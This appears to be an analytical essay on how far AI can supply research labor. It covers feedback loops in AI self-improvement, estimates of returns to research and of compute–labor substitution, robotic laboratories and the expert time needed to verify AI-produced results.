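By this measure, calculators supply some research labor, which is the right result because they replaced human computers. But they save at most 50 hours, however many the laboratory buys. An AI system that cuts the time to 400 hours has taken over 60% of the human work, and the remaining 40% limits the speedup. The calculator and this AI system lie on the same scale, which has no particular point where a tool becomes a researcher.

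Counting hours also avoids having to decide how finely to divide the tasks, but it can give a different number from the share of tasks automated. In the example based on Aghion and colleagues' model, automating half of the tasks had the same effect as quadrupling the number of researchers, so the human hours per result fell by three quarters rather than half.

One could measure this by giving similar projects to teams using different amounts of AI and recording their hours and results. The hardest part would be judging whether the results are equally good. Some projects also have no baseline, because nobody would have attempted them without AI. A measurement from one kind of project would apply to a whole field only if those projects were representative of it.

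Existing data are cruder. Abrishami's *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use* (2026) finds that the share of new mathematics papers acknowledging AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of new papers credited AI with a substantial research contribution. Comparing the two August figures helps distinguish any use of AI from a part in the research itself. But the figures depend on what authors choose to disclose, and they don't measure how many hours AI saved.

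Cunningham and colleagues think one can measure how strongly AI research speeds up as AI improves without first understanding how AI systems differ from people. They ask companies to publish the share of technical advances that AI produces. Like Chan and colleagues, they also want a breakdown of research spending. They found no public data on spending to run AI researchers.

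## When AI researchers help build better AI researchers

When AI does research on AI, rather than on a subject like biology, the result can be a better AI system, which then does more of the next round of research. If this feedback is strong enough, it leads to self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Cunningham and colleagues show that an "intelligence explosion" might not follow once a machine can outdo people at designing machines, although the mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that it "unquestionably" would. Improvements also get harder to find, so even a fully automated AI laboratory could slow down.

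### Weak and strong loops

Chips and photocopiers also helped engineers design their successors. What matters is how much of each improvement comes back.

Suppose a technology becomes 1% better, and the help it gives to research eventually makes it another 0.1% better. This feedback loop has a strength of 0.1. If the technology doubles in quality, the feedback adds 7%, then 0.7%, and then almost nothing. At a strength of 0.5, the gains after a doubling are 41%, 19% and 9%, and the total improvement approaches fourfold. At any strength above 1, each gain is larger than the one before.

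AI's loop could be stronger because AI may do a growing share of the work on its successors. Software improvements also feed back into research sooner, as Chan and colleagues point out. A company can use a better AI system for research almost at once, whereas a better chip usually takes years of manufacturing and construction. A short delay lets a strong loop produce much more change within a few years, though it doesn't make a weak loop strong.

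### Three links and a threshold

Cunningham and colleagues divide the loop into three links:

1. More efficient algorithms give a company a more capable AI system for the same computing power.
2. A more capable system adds to research effort, which combines the work of people, AI systems and experiments.
3. More research effort produces more efficient algorithms.

Each link has an elasticity, the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. The strength of the loop is the product of the three elasticities, and acceleration sustains itself if the product is above 1. If any one elasticity is close to zero, the feedback dies out, even if the other two are large.

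Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train an AI system to a given level. The computing power needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 by 2026. In their calculation, Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples every year. They assume research effort also triples, since leading companies' staff and computing power for experiments have both grown roughly that fast. On these assumptions, efficiency doubles about once each time effort doubles, so the return to research is about 1. This figure already accounts for improvements getting harder to find.

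Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI uses to place AI models on a common scale. Across past models, each doubling of the computing power used in training has added about 4.5 points to the index, which corresponds to an elasticity of 6.5 in the formula. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as doubling computing power.

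The remaining elasticity measures how much research effort increases as an AI system becomes more capable. For acceleration to sustain itself when the other two elasticities are 1 and 6.5, this one has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15. That means each additional point on the index has to add at least 15% to research effort. At that rate, doubling efficiency adds 4.5 points, which roughly doubles research effort, and that in turn doubles efficiency again.

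Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored one point higher than Opus 4.7. By this calculation, Anthropic would have reached the threshold if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

The actual response seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than that model, and in a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold increase in productivity. That is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives a loop strength of 0.56.

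A loop of that strength could not keep accelerating by itself. In the model, though, it eventually makes progress about 2.3 times as fast as it would be without the loop, given the same growth in staff and computing power, since 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) is about 2.3. The multiplier rises steeply as the strength approaches 1, reaching 10 at 0.9.

### How reliable the 9% is

The 9% figure is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate. That figure also describes how much faster people did their own tasks, and people are only one input to research. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training AI models. If AI made only that third of the work four times as productive, total research effort would rise by about 60%, or roughly 3% per point.

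The 9% average may be too low for today, because AI became much more useful for research over the period it covers. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Suppose the first eight of the 16 points raised research effort by only 20% in total. To reach the same fourfold total, the last eight must then have raised it by a factor of 3.3, or about 16% per point, which is roughly at the threshold.

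The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues mention another estimate, covering every stage of development, in which algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year. If research effort still triples each year, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, which is below the estimated response. But research effort may now be growing much faster, which would mean a lower return and a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power that runs AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

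Another way to estimate the response is to look at spending. A company can add AI labor by running more copies of a system or by running a better system. From older data, Cunningham and colleagues infer that one more index point adds about as much AI labor as running 15–30% more copies. If running AI researchers takes up 20% of the research budget, one more point adds only 3–6% to research effort. For one point to add 15%, a company would have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers. Companies don't publish this share.

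These figures suggest that the loop was below the threshold for most of 2025 and early 2026, but they don't show whether it still is. Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

### Returns to research effort

The loop is simpler when AI does all the research. Suppose software that is twice as good lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Progress then speeds up only if doubling the number of AI researchers more than doubles the quality of the software.

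The returns to research effort, r, measure how much software quality improves as cumulative research effort grows. If doubling cumulative effort doubles software quality, r is 1, and if it quadruples quality, r is 2. In the idea production function, r equals λ/(1 − φ). The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an r of about one third for the whole economy, but estimates for AI software are much higher.

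Chan and colleagues rely on *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 in three fields of AI. Ho and Whitfill compared the growth of software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, their proxy for research effort. The results are very uncertain. For reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error, the 90% interval runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

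Ho and Whitfill criticize their own data. It comes from papers on language models, so it leaves out ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which language models now commonly use and which drew heavily on computer vision research. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume that the rate was constant.

One proposed alternative compares OpenAI's inputs with progress in language models. Between 2022 and 2025, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. Weighted by their shares of research spending, these inputs together grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency tripled each year. This gives an r of about 0.96.

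Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the number of AI researchers depends on how efficiently AI systems run, whereas most estimates of r use how efficiently they are trained. Giving most weight to running efficiency, he estimates r at 1.07.

| Field and measure of research effort | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, published papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
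| Computer vision, published papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, staff of leading companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Language models, OpenAI's staff and computing power | 0.96 | not estimated |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Some of the central estimates are above 1 and others are below it, and only the highest has a range entirely above 1. The estimates also don't account for the possibility that AI researchers run short of computing power for experiments. Ho and Whitfill calculate that such a shortage could cut the estimates to about a third of their size, which would put them below 1 in every field.

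### Ten times faster in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues average the estimates for the three fields and get a λ of 1.40 and a 1 − φ of 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Because this is above 1, progress would speed up after full automation. The growth rate of software quality would be proportional to quality raised to the power 0.39 (1.40 − 1.01). Each time quality doubled, progress would become 31% faster, and the next doubling would take 76% as long.

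They take 4.5 months for the first doubling, the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. The table follows their calculation from there.

| Months after full automation | Software quality | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.5 | 2 times | 1.3 times |
| 11 | 8 times | 2.2 times |
| 14 | 32 times | 3.9 times |
| 16 | 128 times | 6.6 times |
| 17 | 512 times | 11 times |

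Progress is therefore more than ten times as fast after about a year and a half. At ten times today's speed, a year's worth of progress takes about five weeks. Most of the speedup comes late. After 11 months, progress is only a little over twice as fast as at the start.

The calculation assumes that r stays constant and that neither computing power nor data limits research. It also assumes that a given improvement in software quality always adds the same percentage to the research workforce, whether it makes AI systems cheaper or more capable.

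A λ of 1.40 is also unusually high. It means doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas economists normally assume it at most doubles the speed. If λ is 0.75 and r is unchanged, the same method gives a tenfold speedup after about two and a half years. Software would also have to improve about 60,000-fold by then, instead of about 370-fold. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that software could become at least a million times more efficient after AI takes over AI research, so even a 60,000-fold improvement might be possible.

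Other choices make the estimate conservative. The calculation starts from today's pace, so it leaves out any immediate, potentially large jump when AI researchers join the workforce. Chan and colleagues base their estimate of millions of AI researchers on OpenAI's computing power, which can generate about ten trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. AI systems use roughly 500,000 tokens on research tasks with an eight-hour limit. Dividing ten trillion by 500,000 gives 20 million AI researchers, with a plausible range from two million to 200 million.

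Taken literally, the formula gives infinite software quality after 19 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that progress in the model can become infinite only if the generation time shrinks towards zero. The generation time is how long it takes to go around the loop once, which includes training the new system and putting it to work. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, the ninth doubling takes about two weeks, but the largest training runs now take three months or more. Companies can shorten the generation time by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, though nobody knows how short it can get this way.

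A fixed generation time would still allow very rapid progress. If a new generation arrived every three months, and successive generations improved software twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold, software would become about 1,000 times better in a year. Ord's argument therefore rules out infinite progress, but not an acceleration that would matter to everyone.

Ord also points out that models of this kind describe a "labour explosion", in which the amount of AI labor of a given quality multiplies. Tadepalli objects to treating quantity and quality as interchangeable, because in the standard model enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Ord regards the result as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But nobody has a good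 measure of what extra intelligence adds to research.

### While people still do some of the tasks

AI research may speed up before AI can do all of it. Tadepalli applies the task model of Aghion and colleagues to AI research, holding computing power and human staff fixed. In this model, better AI raises both the automation share and machine productivity, which here means the amount of work a chip does on tasks AI already performs.

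Acceleration sustains itself only if machine productivity and the share of tasks that are automated both rise fast enough. If only machine productivity rises, the tasks people still do limit research. If only the automated share rises, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labor over more tasks.

How fast the automation share has to rise to sustain acceleration depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ), which Tadepalli sets at 0.61. At that value, the share of tasks that only people can do has to fall by about a quarter with each doubling of cumulative research effort. If σ were close to zero, that share would have to halve. In his model, people always keep some tasks, but acceleration can continue because their share keeps shrinking fast enough.

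To estimate the actual speed, Tadepalli uses data from METR, which measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete by how long they take a skilled person. Since 2023 this length has doubled about every 131 days. From an estimate of how research work is divided between short and long tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. He attributes a little under half of the trend to better software and the rest to more computing power, which his model holds fixed.

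On these figures, automation is advancing 3.45 times as fast as its condition requires. Machine productivity barely meets its own condition, with a return of 1.07. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. He warns that the data are too poor to treat this as the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. He considers the finding that productivity is the tighter constraint more robust, as this was true in 80% of the simulations.

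The automation estimate depends on the strong assumption that a task's length shows how hard it is for AI. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite end. If a small part of research, such as deciding which results to trust, is hard for AI even when the task is short, the share of tasks done by humans could stop shrinking. The second condition would then fail, and the remaining human tasks would limit progress, as in other weak-link models.

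### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

In the discussion so far, the number of chips has been fixed, but AI can also help design better chips and earn the money to buy more of them. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) combines these feedback loops in one model. In the model, an advance in one research sector can speed up research in others, and higher output pays for more research everywhere. Growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

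Feedback loops that are too weak to accelerate growth separately can do so together. As an invented example, suppose a 1% improvement in software speeds up software improvement by 0.6% and hardware improvement by 0.5%, while a 1% improvement in hardware speeds up hardware improvement by 0.6% and software improvement by 0.5%. If each had only its own loop, growth in both would slow down. But when both improve by 1%, each then improves 1.1% faster, so growth accelerates. Estimates for software alone may therefore understate the total feedback.

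Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that this result holds even if some tasks are hard to automate, as long as automation advances fast enough. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, which is the step most in doubt.

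The economic loop can help before that step. With a software loop strength of 0.56, the condition in Cunningham and colleagues' extended model leaves a gap of 0.44, which money from AI could fill by paying for more training computing power. Since capability responds to computing power with an elasticity of 6.5, spending would have to rise by about 7% for each additional index point. The acceleration would no longer happen with fixed computing power, and it would be slower because companies have to make the chips and build the data centers.

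### Acceleration in a narrow set of tasks

A strong loop in AI research may not speed up the rest of science. The loop depends only on the abilities that AI research requires, such as writing efficient code and finding better ways to train a model. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities and distinguish them from broad capabilities, which are useful throughout the economy. AI could keep getting better at improving algorithms while making slow progress at running clinical trials.

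Whether broad capabilities accelerate too depends on how much they gain from each improvement in algorithms, and whether that gain shrinks over time. Suppose that making algorithms 1% more efficient makes further improvements arrive 1.2% faster, so algorithmic progress accelerates. If the same 1% gain also reduces the response of broad capabilities to efficiency by 0.3%, the two effects sum to 0.9, below the 1 needed for acceleration, and broad progress slows down.

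One reason for such a gap is the supply of data. In AI research, a system can change a program, run it and quickly test whether it works better. In biology, as Chan and colleagues note, progress may depend on slower, less reliable and more expensive feedback from the physical world.

The acceleration could also be confined to part of AI research. Suppose a company's training costs are split equally between two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI makes that process ten times cheaper, total costs fall by 45%. Even if the process becomes free, total costs fall by only half, so efficiency at most doubles. Other improvements have a ceiling too. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

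In these cases progress speeds up for a while and then stalls, which Cunningham and colleagues call a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models cheaper to run, and less in designing new kinds of models. A growth spurt would be hard to tell from self-sustaining acceleration while it lasted, because algorithmic efficiency would rise faster and faster in both.

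Narrow progress could still lead to broader progress. While trying to score higher on a benchmark, an AI system might discover how to make models learn from very few examples and keep learning while people use them. The shortage of data in fields where experiments are slow would then matter less, and broad capabilities could catch up quickly.

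## What extra research labor still needs: computing power and experiments

During the computer age, machines became cheaper every year while the number of people trained to use them grew slowly. Abundant AI labor could reverse this, making computers scarcer than researchers. A company with millions of AI researchers might have far more ideas than chips to test them on, so AI could fully count as research labor and still have little effect on science.

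The reversal may already have begun in AI research. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, running an experiment now takes almost no human time but still takes computing power. To test an idea, researchers typically train one model with it and one without, then compare the two. They start with small models because a full-size training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months, but some ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one.

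### What the computing budget pays for

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing power for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million of this paid for the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest went to experiments, basic research, generating training data and other development work. The total comes from figures that OpenAI showed investors, which included a projection for the last quarter. The cost of the final runs is Epoch AI's own rough estimate. GPT-4.5's final run, for example, could plausibly have used 40,000 to 100,000 chips for 90 to 165 days.

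Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish their spending when they went public. Final training runs took 12% of the research computing budget at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of calculations than of spending, because they leave chips idle more often.

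AI labor also competes with experiments for chips. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the company's internal use of AI agents, measured in tokens, grew about 22-fold in six months.

### The ceiling when chips are fixed

The budget shows that companies value experiments, but not whether more researchers could replace some of those experiments. That depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ) between research labor and computing power. If σ is below 1, fixed computing power caps total research effort, however many AI researchers a company runs.

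Whitfill, an economist who has tried to estimate σ, cites a report that OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research computing in 2024. From such figures one can calculate the ceiling as

(total spending ÷ computing spending)^(σ/(1 − σ))

The table shows the result for that $1 billion and for the roughly $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on all research and development computing except final training runs.

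| σ | Ceiling on research effort, counting $1 billion of computing | Ceiling, counting $4.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.7 times | 1.2 times |
| 0.7 | 3.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 0.9 | 119 times | 3.7 times |

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses a σ of 0.7, an estimate for labor and capital in US manufacturing. It argues that at this value, an acceleration driven by software alone would fade before efficiency had improved tenfold. Of the software fields Epoch AI has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in computing power for experiments and the fastest progress. This suggests that experiments matter but, as Epoch AI admits, doesn't show how far labor could replace them.

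Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* replies directly to this argument. The most doubtful part of the argument is the manufacturing figure, because it describes modest changes in the mix of workers and machines. The formula gives odd results for very large changes. At a σ of 0.7, it implies that a 1960s laboratory with the same split between salaries and computing could have raised its research effort only eightfold, even with unlimited computing power. That is hard to believe, since the laboratory's computers could not have trained any of today's AI models.

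### Estimating σ from wages and chip prices

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. Their data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, covering OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

They assume that a company chooses the cheapest mix of staff and computing power for the research it wants to do. When computing gets cheaper relative to wages, the company uses more of it per employee, and the size of this response gives σ. Suppose the relative price of computing halves. Computing power per employee then rises by 41% if σ is 0.5, and fourfold if σ is 2. The equation they fit is

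ln(computing power ÷ staff) = constant + σ × ln(wage ÷ price of computing)

Each company has its own constant, so the estimate depends on how each company's choices changed over time rather than on differences between companies.

The data are rough. The staff numbers include people who do no research. The wage figures come from DeepMind's and OpenAI's accounts for some years, and otherwise mainly from job advertisements and salary websites. The estimate of research computing is the weakest. Whitfill and Wu set it at one third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a news report of that ratio at OpenAI in 2024.

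The baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so computing power and labor would be strong substitutes. Researchers might make up for a shortage of chips by choosing and designing experiments more carefully.

In a second version, Whitfill and Wu assume that useful experiments must grow with the largest models. They replace computing power with the number of nearly full-size experiments a company could run, which is its research computing divided by its training computing. Their estimate of σ is then −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute nothing unless the company also runs more of these experiments.

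| Data or method | σ with computing power | σ with full-size experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Changes in pay predicted from local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

The last row addresses a problem of cause and effect, since researchers who become more productive may both earn more and use more computing power. Whitfill and Wu describe all these results as qualitatively similar. That is true of the right-hand column but less so of the baseline, where σ falls slightly below 1 with the different computing prices. The baseline estimate for 2020 onwards has a standard error of 0.67, so it doesn't rule out a value below 1.

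### Why the two versions disagree

The same events can produce both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, the price of a calculation halves, and a company responds by using eight times as much computing power per employee. Use rose by a factor of 2³ when the price halved, so σ is 3. But if the largest training run has also grown eightfold, the company can run only as many full-size experiments per employee as before, and each one costs four times as much. The number of experiments per employee didn't change when their price quadrupled, so σ is 0.

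Something like this happened at the four companies. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a full-size experiment rose faster than wages.

The fixed ratio of one third is an especially serious problem for the second version because, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge, it amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, σ would be unaffected, but if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong. Epoch AI's breakdown suggests that one third was far too low for OpenAI in 2024, when other research and development computing cost about nine times as much as the final runs.

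Which version is closer to the truth depends largely on how well small experiments predict results in large models. If experiments that used a thousandth of the computing power were reliable, a company could run a thousand of them in place of one full-size experiment. AI researchers who kept getting better at such predictions could do more and more with the same chips.

The evidence so far is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms for the first stage of training have improved 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale, so small experiments may miss much of the benefit. In one Anthropic project, AI agents found a method that worked well in their tests but did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

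*MLS-Bench* (2026) tested whether AI agents use a computing budget well. The agents worked on five problems in training language models. In the standard setup, they could make three full runs with a model of 345 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. In the other setup, they could spend the computing power of the first two runs as they liked, on models as small as 51 million parameters. This freedom generally made their results worse. The tests date from spring 2026, and newer agents may do better.

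AI can also save computing power by improving efficiency, even if it doesn't run better experiments. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously made several efficiency improvements as part of an effort that included getting more output from the same hardware. Such savings free up chips for experiments, but each improvement can be made only once.

### An experiment that could settle it

Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. The data are poor, and it is unclear whether larger training runs require larger experiments. Whitfill adds that σ may change over time. If it started above 1 and later fell below 1, AI progress could accelerate for a while and then fade.

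The most direct test would be for an AI company to randomly assign its research teams different amounts of labor and computing power, then compare their progress. Because this would be expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labor instead of people. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

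But doubling labor is too small a change to reveal much about σ. With OpenAI's split between $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for computing, twice the labor would raise research effort by 26% if σ is 0.5 and by 38% if σ is 2.58. Managers can hardly guess precisely enough to tell these apart. A hundred times the labor would multiply research effort by 1.7 at a σ of 0.5 and by 27 at 2.58. A company could give a team that much labor only by using AI agents, so the test may be more informative with AI labor than with people, provided that the agents don't use the chips set aside for experiments.

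The answer matters when AI does research to improve AI. If σ is below 1, progress would not keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, even with high returns to research effort. Tadepalli left this limit out of his simulations.

### When the supply of chips grows

Companies are buying chips quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power grows about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes even larger long-term plans.

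A shortage of chips would probably limit research to the pace of growth in chip supply rather than stop it. That pace is close to the rate at which leading companies have expanded their staff and computing power for experiments in recent years, which is about threefold a year, so AI progress could stay fast without accelerating. If useful experiments must be nearly as large as the largest training runs, however, more chips help only when computing power for research grows faster than those runs. Growth in chip supply could also slow. Cunningham and colleagues mention at least 20 US data center projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition.

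### Research as one source of growth

Research in the wider economy requires more than chips, and it accounts for only part of economic growth. Epoch AI's essay on broad automation breaks down the growth of US labor productivity, which averaged about 1.9% a year between 1988 and 2022. About half came from giving each worker more capital, such as machines and buildings. Another 0.8 percentage points came from total factor productivity, the growth not explained by extra capital or labor. Official estimates attribute 0.2 of these points to private research, and Epoch AI attributes about the same amount to public research. By this count, research explains half of total factor productivity growth but only a fifth of labor productivity growth. Part of that fifth depends on laboratories and equipment as well as researchers.

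One objection is that such figures miss much of the benefit of research, because other companies can use the results. Epoch AI answers that productivity also depends on many other things, such as management and learning on the job. Even if research caused all growth in total factor productivity, as Bloom and colleagues assume, a 1% increase in research spending would raise output by about 0.3%, half the effect of a 1% increase in labor.

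Another objection is that the accounting treats investment in machines as separate from research, although new ideas are part of what makes new machines worth buying. In Trammell and Korinek's growth model, a 1% advance in technology eventually raises output per worker by about 1.5%, because companies respond by adding machines. With that adjustment, research would account for nearly a third of labor productivity growth instead of a fifth.

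Research's modest share of productivity growth can still matter if research speeds up enough. If research contributed 4 percentage points a year instead of 0.4, labor productivity would grow by 5.5% a year. Epoch AI accepts that fully automating research would add at least a few percentage points to growth, but claims that automating ordinary work would add more, because the economy spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor.

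Epoch AI also doubts that AI could automate research before other kinds of work. It took 14 tasks that medical scientists do from a US survey of occupations and judged that abstract reasoning alone was enough for six of them. Only one of those six was among the five most important tasks, which also included handling toxic materials safely and preparing tissue samples. Epoch AI made this assessment when GPT-4.5 was current. AI agents have since become much better at long tasks on a computer, but the physical work still requires human hands or robots.

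### Laboratories that run overnight

Robots already do some experimental work. *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026) describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots make and test new materials at night with nobody present. They mix and grind powders, bake them and examine the products with X-rays. They also measure how well ions move through battery materials. An AI agent interprets the results and proposes the next experiments.

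If a rack jams, a sample spills or an ingredient runs out, the work stops, and the robots can't always restart it. The system then alerts a graduate student, who can log in from bed, check the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. People also set the direction of the research and improve the machines. Early on, they had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

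The A-Lab works through experiments about 100 times as fast as a human researcher. Running around the clock instead of 40 hours a week accounts for only a factor of about four. The rest has to come from handling more samples at once, working faster and waiting less between steps. More robots and ovens could extend these gains, but extra AI scientists without them would mainly add to the backlog of untested hypotheses. In some fields, more equipment wouldn't help much either. A clinical trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years, even if an AI designs it.

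Faster experiments also don't guarantee sound results. In 2023, the A-Lab's scientists reported in *Nature* that the lab had made dozens of new materials within days. The paper was later corrected, after outside researchers questioned whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims.

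## The cost of checking AI's work

Outside researchers found the problems in the A-Lab's results. Someone has to check any AI-produced research that may be wrong, and the people able to do so are often the experts whose labor AI is supposed to replace. A sceptic can therefore accept that AI does research and still expect it to speed up science only a little. On this view, AI complements experts for as long as they have to check its work, and the supply of experts still limits the pace of science.

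### Hours per accepted result

Suppose an expert needs h hours to produce a result by hand. An AI system can produce answers at almost no cost, but the expert needs v hours to check each one, and a fraction p of them are right. On average, the expert checks 1/p answers to find a right one, so an accepted result takes v/p hours. This is its verification cost, the expert time needed to establish that a piece of AI output is correct and useful. The table shows the outcome when a result takes ten hours by hand.

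| Hours to check one answer (v) | Share of answers that are right (p) | Hours per accepted result | Gain over working by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 4 | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 10% | 20 | half as fast |
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 5 times |
| 0.1 | 50% | 0.2 | 50 times |

In the first row, the expert gets 2.5 times as much done, however many AI systems are running, because more systems would only add to the answers waiting to be checked. In the second row, using AI is slower than working by hand, because the expert spends 20 hours checking ten answers to find one that is correct. AI saves time only if p is larger than v/h, which is 20% when checking takes two hours.

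Improving the AI's accuracy, p, can raise the expert's output even when adding more AI does not. If p rises from 50% to 100%, the expert's output doubles. The gain is then at its limit of h/v, which is 5, and only faster checking can raise it further.

So the sceptic's argument is partly right. In the first row, AI and the expert's checking time are strict complements, since neither yields an accepted result without the other. But AI has also replaced six of the expert's ten hours, so measured by human hours per result, it supplies research labor. The gain can also be large even though experts remain just as indispensable. When checking takes six minutes, they produce 50 times as much.

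In Benjamin Jones's task model, a 1% improvement in machines at their existing tasks initially speeds up progress by 1% multiplied by the machines' share of research spending. If human checking took up 90% of a laboratory's budget and machines took up the other 10%, AI that was 10% better at its tasks would speed up progress by only about 1%. But Jones holds human productivity fixed, so his formula leaves out the time experts save when more accurate AI gives them fewer wrong answers.

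### What the simple model leaves out

The formula assumes that a second attempt at a problem is as likely to succeed as the first. Suppose instead that AI always solves half the problems and always fails at the rest. An expert who checks one answer per problem and solves the failed ones by hand needs an average of seven hours per result, so the gain is 1.4 times instead of 2.5. Cutting the checking time to six minutes raises the gain only to about two times, because half the problems still take ten hours each.

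The larger gains return if the expert can skip the problems AI fails to solve. A mathematician with a long list of open problems may be happy with whichever ones AI can solve, but an engineer designing a bridge has to solve every problem in the design.

Checks can also miss errors. Suppose experts accept every right answer and catch 90% of the wrong ones. If half of the AI system's answers are right, about 9% of the accepted results are wrong. If only a tenth are right, 47% of the accepted results are wrong, even though the experts are as careful as before.

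Other omissions make the model too pessimistic. Experts can often reuse a check. If they spend 100 hours writing a set of tests and then run it on 1,000 answers, they spend an average of six minutes per answer.

AI can also screen the answers before an expert sees them. Suppose a screening system passes all the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If 10% of the original answers were right, 36% of the answers that reach the expert are right, and the expert time needed per accepted result falls from 20 hours to 5.6. In this case, running more AI raises output without adding experts. But the ceiling of h/v still applies unless the experts stop checking and leave the decision to the screening system.

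How far they can safely do that depends on whether the AI systems make the same mistakes. Two systems that each miss 10% of errors will together miss 1% if their mistakes are independent, but 10% if they miss the same errors.

Finally, somebody has to tell the AI what they want. If this takes half an hour per result, the 50-fold gain in the table falls to 14-fold. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that this work remains even when checking is automatic and takes no human time, and that it grows in proportion to the size of the job. Proportional growth fits a large software project, in which people make many small decisions along the way. It fits mathematics less well, because a one-sentence question can have a hundred-page proof.

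### Tasks that are cheap to automate and expensive to verify

The most detailed economic theory of this problem comes from Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*. They give every task in the economy a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and knowledge accumulate. The cost to verify is

expert's wage × feedback delay ÷ expert's experience

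The feedback delay is the time until the outcome shows whether the work was good. It is a few milliseconds for an error that stops a program from running, and years for an investment in a new company. A long delay is expensive even if reading the AI system's proposal takes only an hour, because somebody remains responsible for any error that nobody has noticed yet. Experience shortens the wait, since an expert can often foresee the outcome, but experts also charge for their experience. If an expert with twice as much experience as another waits half as long but earns three times the wage, their verification costs 50% more.

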